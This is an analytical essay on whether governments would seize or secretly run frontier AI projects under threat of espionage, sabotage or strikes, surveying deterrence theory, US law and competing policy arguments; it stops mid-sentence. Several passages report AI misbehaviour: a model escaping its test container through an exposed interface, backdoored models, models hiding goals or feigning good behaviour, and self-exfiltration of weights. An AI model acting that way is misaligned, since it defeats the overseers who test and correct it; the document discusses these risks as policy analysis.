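# Military and intelligence control of AI projects under threat of attack

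## What a state takeover of an AI project would involve

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The leading American-owned developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In China, private and partly private firms in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou do similar work under closer state supervision. These systems write software, answer questions and help with research. Some can also find unknown security flaws in other people's code, which makes them useful to armies and spy agencies. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead therefore has a reason to steal or damage the rival's work, and a government that expects such attacks has a reason to put its own companies' projects under military or intelligence control.

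A state has taken over an AI project once a military or intelligence body has the final say over the project's staff, access, research and release, even if private investors still hold every share.

### What an attacker could damage

A developer makes a model by running a very large calculation on many thousands of specialised chips in a data center, often for months. This training run adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can use the model if they have enough chips. An attacker can target the weights, the training data, the code, the chips, the cooling and power supply, or the people who hold the passwords.

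Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arrange these attacks as a ladder. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. Their ladder climbs as follows:

- Espionage: agents read a developer's internal messages, break into the phones of its staff or get inside its buildings. For most companies, the three think, one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.
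- Covert sabotage: hackers or blackmailed insiders tamper with training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
- Overt cyberattack: attackers delete code, or knock out a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the victim can see that someone did it.
- Physical strikes on data centers or on the power plants that feed them.
- Wider hostilities: attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

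Covert sabotage is hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a weak model may be the result of sabotage or just a bad run. Hendrycks and colleagues group the theft of weights with covert sabotage, though theft leaves the victim's copy intact and is ordinary espionage. Theft may be the most immediate worry of all those listed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but this is a podcast host's judgement, not a documented case.

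Vetted staff, sealed networks and tight access rules defend an AI project against spies, thieves and insiders, but not against airstrikes. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the cost of the whole project into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that took over an AI company for fear of sabotage would therefore gain protection mainly against lower-level attacks, such as espionage and covert sabotage.

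From the ladder the three derive a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other would strike back. A rival with vastly more powerful AI would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The others would therefore sabotage its project before it got that far and, knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the default situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge, build data centers far from cities, leave them unfortified, and accept inspections so that attackers spare ordinary consumer services. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists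 from getting the technology, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and reach each other's projects. A takeover that sealed a project off would take that access away from rivals.

### How secrecy works

In the United States, an authorised official classifies information by judging that its release would harm national security and marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm the official expects. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Research that a company does with its own money and staff falls outside the order until a contract or a takeover brings it under government ownership or control. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it.

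A security clearance is the state's permission for a named person to see classified information. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and the agency then grants or refuses the clearance, which it can later withdraw. Courts mostly stay out of these decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service appeals board could not review the merits of a refusal. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify. This would seriously restrict an AI project, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large fraction of the top researchers in any American national project would be Chinese nationals.

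Under the need-to-know rule, people with a security clearance may see a secret document only if their assigned work requires it. Compartmentation takes the rule further. Managers divide a secret project into parts, list who may see each one, and show people only the part their own work requires. Many of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War did not know what their machines were for.

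Cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements that bind them for life, and people who held the more sensitive kinds of access must submit what they write about their work to government reviewers before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim that it contained classified information.

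An engineer in a classified AI program who finds that a model hides its mistakes from its testers can tell colleagues in her own compartment, but not a cleared colleague who works on something else or a university researcher who has spent years studying that fault. If she leaves and writes an article, reviewers read it before it is published. She can still use some official channels, and her protection in using them depends on whistleblower law.

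AI companies also keep secrets, and some already divide their work in a similar way. But a company can choose to publish a result or invite in an outside tester. Under classification, the state makes that decision, and an employee who goes ahead without its approval risks prison.

### From reporting duties to seizure

State control comes in degrees. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American path in which developers first report on their models, computing clusters and accidents, and let government testers, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine new models. Officials then gain a say over risky releases, who may use certain capabilities, and whether a company may publish its models' weights. After that, the government becomes involved in companies' operations through classified work, secure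 facilities, dependence on defense contracts, and government direction of computing capacity. The most extreme form is outright seizure, which the article treats as an option for a crisis or for when everything else has failed.

People often call the stages before seizure soft nationalization, and what governments have done so far falls mostly within them. A takeover begins during operational integration, when the company can no longer refuse, though outsiders may find that point hard to see. The Cairo Review expects the American companies to end up looking like defense contractors, privately owned but with clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for another halfway form, "golden shares", which are small stakes that would let a government veto company decisions when public safety is at risk.

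China gets similar control by a different method, which the Cairo Review calls steering. The government registers models, allocates computing power, places orders through state-owned firms and gives administrative guidance, so it has little need to expropriate companies. It also has a reason not to, because a nationalized company might lose its best engineers.

The legal tool discussed most often in the United States is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and give them priority. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. President Biden used Title VII in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety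 tests.

The extent of the government's power over AI companies under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is unsettled. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers. Agencies regularly use the first, which puts their orders ahead of other customers' for products a company already sells. The second, which lets the government force new contracts on a company or allocate its services on conditions the president sets, has hardly been used since the Korean War. If the Pentagon demanded an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, Rozenshtein argues, both sides would have a decent argument, though the statute's breadth perhaps favors the government. If it ordered the company to retrain the model without its safety restrictions, that would look much more like demanding a new product,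 which the act does not clearly allow. On this reading, the DPA gives the government a stronger claim to access existing models than to direct research, and a takeover would require both.

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government seize property, because Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would have to find the authority in another statute or ask Congress for it. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

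The act is also temporary, and most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August text for a stopgap spending law, and CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that the president was invoking the act again in October to raise fuel production. A longer renewal, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If Congress passed it in that form, an attack on an AI data center could have legal as well as political consequences, because the president could declare an emergency over it and then use Title I.

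The government needs no special authority to exert control through contracts. As a large customer, it can set the terms it wants and drop a supplier that objects. In February 2026 the Pentagon went further with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They then chose the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare argues that this exceeded what the statute authorizes.

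Export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, are a less precise tool. They can cut a company off from foreign customers. They can also cut it off from some of its own staff, because American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the Trump administration imposed them on a frontier AI company in 2026 with little justification, and that a White House official expects to use them again on companies that do not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, has long opposed discretionary powers of this kind, but its specific objection here is that no statute or published threshold sets out when the government may act.

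### Two separate questions

State control and secrecy do not always go together. Anthropic supplied its models for classified government work but kept the right to limit their use, which led to the dispute of February 2026. Kim gives the Tennessee Valley Authority as an example of state control without secrecy. This public corporation took over a government dam and power works that Henry Ford had wanted to lease, and it sold its electricity openly. The Manhattan Project was both state-run and secret, and people discussing a state takeover of AI usually assume that it would be too.

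Whether the threat of attack leads to a takeover depends on how governments behave. The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington toward much tighter control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these is an attack on an American project. The list for Beijing includes war or an acute crisis over Taiwan, which is closer to such an attack. A takeover that followed sabotage could therefore still have other causes, such as the military's wish for assured access.

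Whether a state takeover would make AI development more careful than it is among companies racing one another depends on how much testing the project does before each step, who can order a stop, and how much risk of losing control of the system its leaders will accept. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would allow no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They also expect that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Both cases involve states, so state command alone doesn't determine how careful a project will be.

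State command and secrecy may even have opposite effects on safety. An agency with the final say can order a pause that no company in a race would risk, while secrecy shuts out people who might notice that a pause is due. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier development, rate the risk of losing control as high under an American national project, even though they think such a project could impose safeguards centrally. They rate the risk as equally high if private companies carry on much as now, and as medium in a world where states slow each other's development by threatening sabotage. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

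## The case for putting threatened AI projects under state control

Advocates of a takeover argue that a company cannot hold off a large state's intelligence service for long, so private control would leave the country's most important defense project with an organisation that cannot protect it. The idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it reached Washington in 2024. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programs on the same model in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) makes the most detailed case so far, much of which builds on a prediction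 from 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. That June he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In one, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

He expected officials to behave as they had over Covid in early 2020, when they ignored the danger until it was close and then spent trillions of dollars within weeks. A frightening demonstration, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons, might prompt them to act. So might the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American labs, which would give every member of Congress a strong opinion. He thought security alone made a government project necessary. On this account, theft is at least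 as likely as sabotage to lead the government to step in.

Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allowed that the army might employ researchers directly. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. This would be a government takeover even if private investors kept their shares.

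Apart from the risk of espionage, Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) is a weapon, then "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button." He noted that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for two centuries, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. Because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a government AI project.

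Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he was also recommending the government project when he called it the only sane option. He was not confident that the government would run it competently. Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he is an AI investor. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply by someone at an AI startup, disputes the historical comparison, arguing that most military technologies never required the state to control a whole industry to protect its secrets. The reply also asks which step the government would need to stop China from reproducing, and doubts that it is the software around a model, since a few engineers can build that in months.

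*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which Dubach updated in August 2026, finds that Aschenbrenner's predictions about infrastructure have largely held up, while most of his political ones have not come true or have gone into reverse. The date he gave for the government project has not yet arrived. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and would have a good deal to lose, said he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, Futurism reported in March 2026. He added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory.

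### What the Harris brothers found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI and national security. They spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at the top labs, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they also toured a working data center that housed AI clusters for a big cloud company, with former special forces operators who assessed it as a target. They redacted parts of the published text and randomised the length of the redactions.

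They first conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws he knew of while working there. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that managers and security staff knew of both flaws and left them unfixed for months.

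The data center, which cost about $2 billion, was also vulnerable. One of the operators estimated that he could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Many parts in data centers come from China. The Taiwanese firm ASPEED makes about 70 percent of the controller chips that monitor servers even when they are off, and the brothers expect that Chinese intelligence is already targeting the company.

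Harris and Harris give two reasons why the state has to step in rather than leave companies to buy better security. First, the most advanced attack methods are classified, and so are many of the defenses, so a company cannot know what it has to withstand. One former military security specialist told them that he would not trust an AI chip to resist an attack by a state unless the National Security Agency or the CIA had helped to design it. Second, the law bars American agencies from spying on American companies, but China spies on them, so the Chinese government may learn of an American company's breakthrough before the Pentagon does.

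These reasons support some kinds of state involvement better than others. The brothers' first recommendation on lab security is for the government to share threat intelligence with the companies regularly, which needs no takeover. They also say that defending against the $20,000 attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Vetting staff would be harder to leave to the companies. Researchers told the brothers that a single idea, explained in a ten-minute conversation, could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently. Guarding against that means investigating people's families and travel, reading their messages and sending some of them away, and few companies would do this to their best staff.

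### How much of this anyone can check

The main weakness of the Harris report is its evidence. The brothers leave almost all their witnesses anonymous, so readers cannot find out which lab a story concerns, when it happened or whether anyone has since fixed the fault. The redactions remove the technical details that an independent engineer would need to test the claims about attacks. People who have spent their careers in espionage may also be quick to suspect spying, and former employees may have grievances. The brothers advise the government, and several times in the report they offer officials private briefings. Firms like theirs would have more work if Washington took their advice.

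There are good reasons for the secrecy. A lab employee who talks about security flaws may lose his job, and nobody should publish instructions for wrecking a data center. Harris and Harris also include some dissent, such as that of OpenAI employees who rejected the harsher criticisms of the company's board. They cite public cases too: a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, hackers who tried to trick OpenAI staff into giving up access, and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These cases show that China wants the technology and sometimes obtains valuable material, but not that anyone has copied the weights of a leading American model. The claim that every lab is penetrated is an expert judgement that outsiders cannot test.

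Part of the argument has firmer support in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND of what it would take to stop attackers from stealing a frontier model. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior people at frontier AI companies. They included an attack method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. According to Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, this produced 38 distinct methods.

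The study also defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Level 1 keeps out amateurs, Level 3 defends against criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a hostile state has made a priority target. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at Level 2 or 3 and estimates that Level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. It concludes that companies will probably need the government, both for expertise and because no company gains enough from that much security to pay for it alone. In the Harris interviews, a security expert who works with the labs said that even Level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and a former Mossad hacker called Level 5 "really hard".

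RAND's study covered only theft and excluded government action, so it supports the claim that companies need state help against the strongest attackers but does not show that the state must run the project. The same is true of later work on RAND's security levels. Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan. It is designed to supplement the federal government's existing catalogue of security controls, and a private company could adopt it without giving up command of its project.

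A follow-up RAND study poses a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to leave the labs alone. It covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This supports the worry about the ten-minute conversation and is perhaps the best argument for security clearances that supporters of state control have.

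### Theft followed by sabotage

Harris and Harris worry most about theft combined with sabotage. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence notices that an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and begins to damage the lab's remaining efforts in a deniable way. It then gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies, which complete the development. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought this the most likely outcome if nothing changes. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," the brothers write. If so, a company that cuts corners to stay ahead of China gains nothing.

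The brothers also argue that a developer in a race cannot protect its weights unless it protects its data center from destruction. If an enemy destroys a company's only highly secure site, the company must either stop while its rival catches up or move to an ordinary data center, where the enemy can steal the weights. Dan Hendrycks, one of the three originators of MAIM, pointed out to them that this holds only in a race. If both states merely want to stop each other from building superintelligence, a company that has lost its data center can store its weights somewhere safe and wait.

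No one has documented a case of a state doing all of this to an AI lab. The thief would also need enough chips to finish the work. Harris and Harris themselves report that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has called American export controls on chips its main constraint.

### Why security and control belong together

Harris and Harris argue that control and security "aren't separable", in answer to the objection that a takeover might keep spies out and still produce a dangerous system. An attacker who could alter the training data might plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger. The model could then pass its safety tests and still follow the attacker's commands. A former Mossad operative said the worst thing that could happen was an American superweapon with such a backdoor.

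Poor control over an AI model also weakens security. During a test of OpenAI's o1-preview model in 2024, the software container that it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left exposed, used it to get out of its own container and obtained the answer another way. A more capable system might copy its own weights out of a secure facility. Such a model is an insider threat, and keeping foreigners out of the building would not stop it.

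On this view, better security also gives a project more time for safety research. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reliably. Twelve current or former lab researchers discussed this with the brothers, and they typically put the chance of losing control at between 10 and 80 percent. A project with a long lead can stop to work on the problem, but one whose rival has a copy of everything would risk being overtaken if it stopped. This is the argument's strongest link between state security and careful development.

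The value of a lead depends on what the project's leaders do with the time, however. Harris and Harris expect competition with China to press a national project to deploy its systems quickly, possibly before anyone has solved the control problem. They say that fear of failure must not hold America back. A project that exists to preserve a lead may well be reluctant to give up part of it to work on control.

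### What commerce does to caution

Harris and Harris blame the labs' weak security on a culture that prizes speed. That culture does little harm in ordinary software, where the worst outcome is that a company fails. A former OpenAI researcher gave them a less charitable explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders fully understood the threat but expected only a minor penalty for bad security, whereas tightening it might make them lose the race.

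The same incentives affect safety. The brothers write that companies use control techniques mostly to keep their products from embarrassing them, and that nobody pays for methods that would still work on a superintelligence. Many insiders doubted that their managers would act on signs that a model was deceiving its testers. Some also said that their labs used policy staff to filter what officials heard and forbade technical researchers to speak to the government directly.

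A state project would remove the commercial motive and could fund work that no investor wants. The rivalry with China would remain, however, and it creates similar pressure. Advocates therefore have to rely on the discipline of state programs to counter that pressure, and earlier weapons programs provide mixed evidence of such discipline.

### The project they propose

Harris and Harris want a public-private partnership. After talking to officials in dozens of departments and agencies, they came to favor the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, with support from the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the state could run such a project from day to day. The AI labs would therefore build the models, and the government would supervise, with close attention to security,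 control and the chain of command. Investors would earn returns from whatever the project could safely sell.

They propose several safeguards inside it:

- Before any training run that might produce major weapons capabilities, several leaders would have to sign off. Each would answer for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control.
- An AI control ombudsman, an idea from a former senior intelligence executive, would judge the risk of raising a model's capabilities or loosening its containment. The post would go to a full-time technical expert with some authority over the whole project and direct access to its leaders.
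- Researchers would have strong legal protection when they told the project's leaders something that their own managers disputed. The brothers also want a duty to report problems, and overseers who talk to the technical staff directly.
- The project would reserve computing power and staff for research on control methods that could scale to superintelligence. Government money would pay for most of it.

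The brothers also want the power to halt development if there are signs of a serious security breach, technical evidence that controlling a superintelligence will be too hard, or signs that oversight is about to fail. If tests showed that a model had become dangerously persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

This list goes further than any company's promises and counters the charge that advocates of a takeover care only about beating China, but it lacks detail on the hardest points. Harris and Harris want sign-off to be fast, but they don't say how many people must sign off, which decisions count as major, or who could order a halt. Their protection for dissent covers only concerns raised with the project's own leadership and overseers, so it would not help a researcher who wanted to warn the public or consult an independent safety researcher. They concede that security will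 keep the controlling group small, which they call "a recipe for the worst kind of corruption". Their remedy is a chain of command that answers to elected officials, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.

The project would also work from the beginning with teams that disrupt Chinese AI efforts, because every experienced operator the brothers consulted told them that defense alone would fail. The project's power consumption would reveal it to China from the start, and the brothers expect China to try to sabotage it. They argue that private companies would provoke the same attacks as they neared superintelligence. That may be true, but then a takeover would not end the threat of attack, and the government would be carrying out sabotage as well as facing it.

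### Stopping one project instead of several

Aschenbrenner argued for a government project partly because no company in a race wants to pause alone. He wrote that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and that separate labs would have to coordinate to do so. He thought regulation would be too slow for a period in which the situation might change every week.

Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they also accept that centralizing American AI development under the government might make it simpler to slow or halt later, because fewer developers would have to agree. If the project decided its own strategy was too dangerous, it could even turn to designing the technology to enforce a halt. This concession from two critics supports the argument, though they offer it only as a possibility. They write that a national project would rush, leave minimal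 time for caution and make problems harder to notice.

One order from the top could stop a single project, whereas stopping several companies would require a law or an agreement that all of them trusted. But the order would stop only the American project, and someone would first have to see a reason to give it. Harris and Harris address the first problem through espionage. They say better intelligence on Chinese progress might give Washington the option, which it now lacks, of not building superintelligence at all if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

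## The case against moving AI development into secret programs

Critics of a takeover mostly share the advocates' alarm about spies and thieves, but they object to different parts of the remedy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) objects to secrecy, whoever runs the project, and he has company secrets in mind at least as much as state ones. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a self-described rough note for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) object to merging the labs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) object to racing for superintelligence at all.

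All of these objections apply to the program Harris and Harris propose, because it would be secret, unified and in a race with China. A government that supervised several companies separately and published its safety tests would avoid most of them.

### Too few people checking for danger

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its system will not cause a disaster. Kokotajlo worries that few people would get to examine one. He guesses that the public usually hears about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown, and to use the system in the meantime to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest models were trustworthy. An equally small group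 of company leaders and executive-branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Any group of experts would disagree about some of those decisions. Engineers might offer to retrain a model so that people could follow its reasoning, but this would take time and money and make the model somewhat less capable. A model might also behave well in every test while someone on the team suspects that it is pretending. Kokotajlo thinks the White House could not judge such questions itself and would hesitate to bring in many outside experts who could, because any of them might leak.

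Engineers can find and fix most faults, but a model with the wrong goals might hide those goals or resist correction. A single such model could be catastrophic if it were also more capable than its supervisors and had wide access to their systems. Kokotajlo expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few faults of this kind. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a superhuman system whose makers wrongly believe it has the goals they intended.

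He would keep the weights secret but make the debate about safety public. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and their safety case, and let staff criticise it publicly without vetting. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

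The case against secrecy assumes that outsiders would notice problems that insiders miss, and that the insiders would then listen. Kokotajlo points out that SpaceX simulates its Starship launches with well-understood physics and the rocket still blows up, whereas nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire. This comparison is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but it does not show that ten thousand academics would catch them before the company did.

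AI companies are already secretive, as defenders of a takeover can point out, and Kokotajlo's own forecast starts from company secrecy. But a legislature can order a company to publish, and public pressure sometimes shames one into it, whereas the officials who classified a program also decide what it may release.

Supporters of secrecy can also reply that openness helps China. Kokotajlo used to agree, fearing that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can, and that Beijing will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at major labs share the suspicion of Chinese penetration that Harris and Harris reported. His argument would be weaker if a government takeover kept China out through vetting and sealed networks. Publishing test scores would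 then tell Beijing something new, although a safety case would still give it little help in building a model.

### Too much power in too few hands

The advocates believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, the few people in charge of it, whether they ran a company or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed.

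Aschenbrenner trusted the American military partly because its officers refuse illegal orders, but that safeguard works only while leaders need officers. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone, and the heads of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to themselves.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would make a hidden loyalty easier to install. Competing labs have the expertise to spot one and a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes each lab to sell its best models, so nobody keeps a large private advantage for long. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work closely with a government led by one president. Its founders could impose market mechanisms and legal limits on it, but the project could survive without them, so later leaders could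 drop them.

Kokotajlo describes a less sinister route, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control and might ask their AI how to avoid one. He also explains why even power-hungry project leaders would tell the president early. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

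Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is an unelected chief executive, and this argument has some force. Hadshar and Davidson concede that one company could pull far ahead of the others once AI systems did its research, concentrating power without any takeover. To prevent this, the government could make the leading company offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Such rules need a state that is strong enough to enforce them on a hugely powerful company but does not then take further control itself.

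Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain. Their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who shares the higher estimates that lab researchers gave Harris and Harris might accept more concentrated power in return for a single off switch.

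### A project that invites the attack

Katzke and Futerman assume, as people who favor a race do, that the first state to build superintelligence will be able to overcome every other state's military, including its nuclear forces, and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might consider a limited strike on data centers or chip plants less dangerous than waiting.

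They consider and reject three ways the United States might avoid this. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race. The project might stay secret, but its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers would probably reveal it. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work.

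If Chinese spies can get into a secret government AI project, China keeps pace and the United States gains little by running it. But if security keeps out hackers and spies, China may turn to force, such as airstrikes. Gathering the work in one heavily guarded place also gives an attacker one target instead of several.

Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what they call the monopoly strategy, an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a desert compound filled with chips the government obtained through the Defense Production Act. Satellites could easily see it, a rival could attack it before it finished its work, and its purpose would alarm everyone outside it. They expect extreme escalation as the typical outcome and human extinction as the worst. Even a project that kept control of its AI and never produced a superweapon would do damage, since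 Beijing would still treat the attempt as a severe escalation. They do not object to government involvement as such, and they want tight security around model weights to keep them from terrorists.

Hadshar and Davidson add that a merged project might provoke attacks earlier, before it had finished its defenses, and that China might blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips. They still think the merged project's weights would be harder to steal than those of several companies, but they cannot say whether the stronger defenses would outweigh the stronger motive to attack.

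The Harris brothers reply that private companies would provoke the same attacks, and Katzke and Futerman's own evidence partly supports them. One of the statements Katzke and Futerman expect to worry Beijing comes from a private citizen, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The objection is mainly to that goal, so it would remain whoever ran the project. But a military program leaves less doubt about its purpose than a company, which may only want customers, and classification stops a rival from checking. The evidence that states would attack is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war, but players in a game risk nothing.

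Some opponents of secret programs think states can avoid an AI race because each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did.

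Fear can still make a race rational. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government does not. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead. The payoffs are also open to dispute. A government confident that it can control superintelligence might rather be the only one to have it than join a shared halt, and would then race even if it trusted its rival to stop. But if Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, secrecy does direct harm, because a rival that cannot see inside a project has less reason to believe that the project is restrained.

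### Judging the project by its speed

A government that sets up a project to beat China will probably judge it by whether it is ahead. Hadshar and Davidson accept that pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, and that a longer lead would leave more time to pause. But if Washington had justified the merger by the need to win, pausing might become politically harder when it mattered most. China might also respond by merging its own projects, while bureaucracy slowed the American one. Competition also sometimes makes companies safer, because they examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible, and a merged project would lose that benefit.

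Katzke and Futerman think an AI that gave one state a decisive advantage would have to improve faster than rivals could copy or stop it, which would leave researchers very little time to develop ways to control it. They also think a race to build such an AI would draw people and chips away from that work.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, shows how such a program might take shape without anyone deciding on a takeover. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, month by month:

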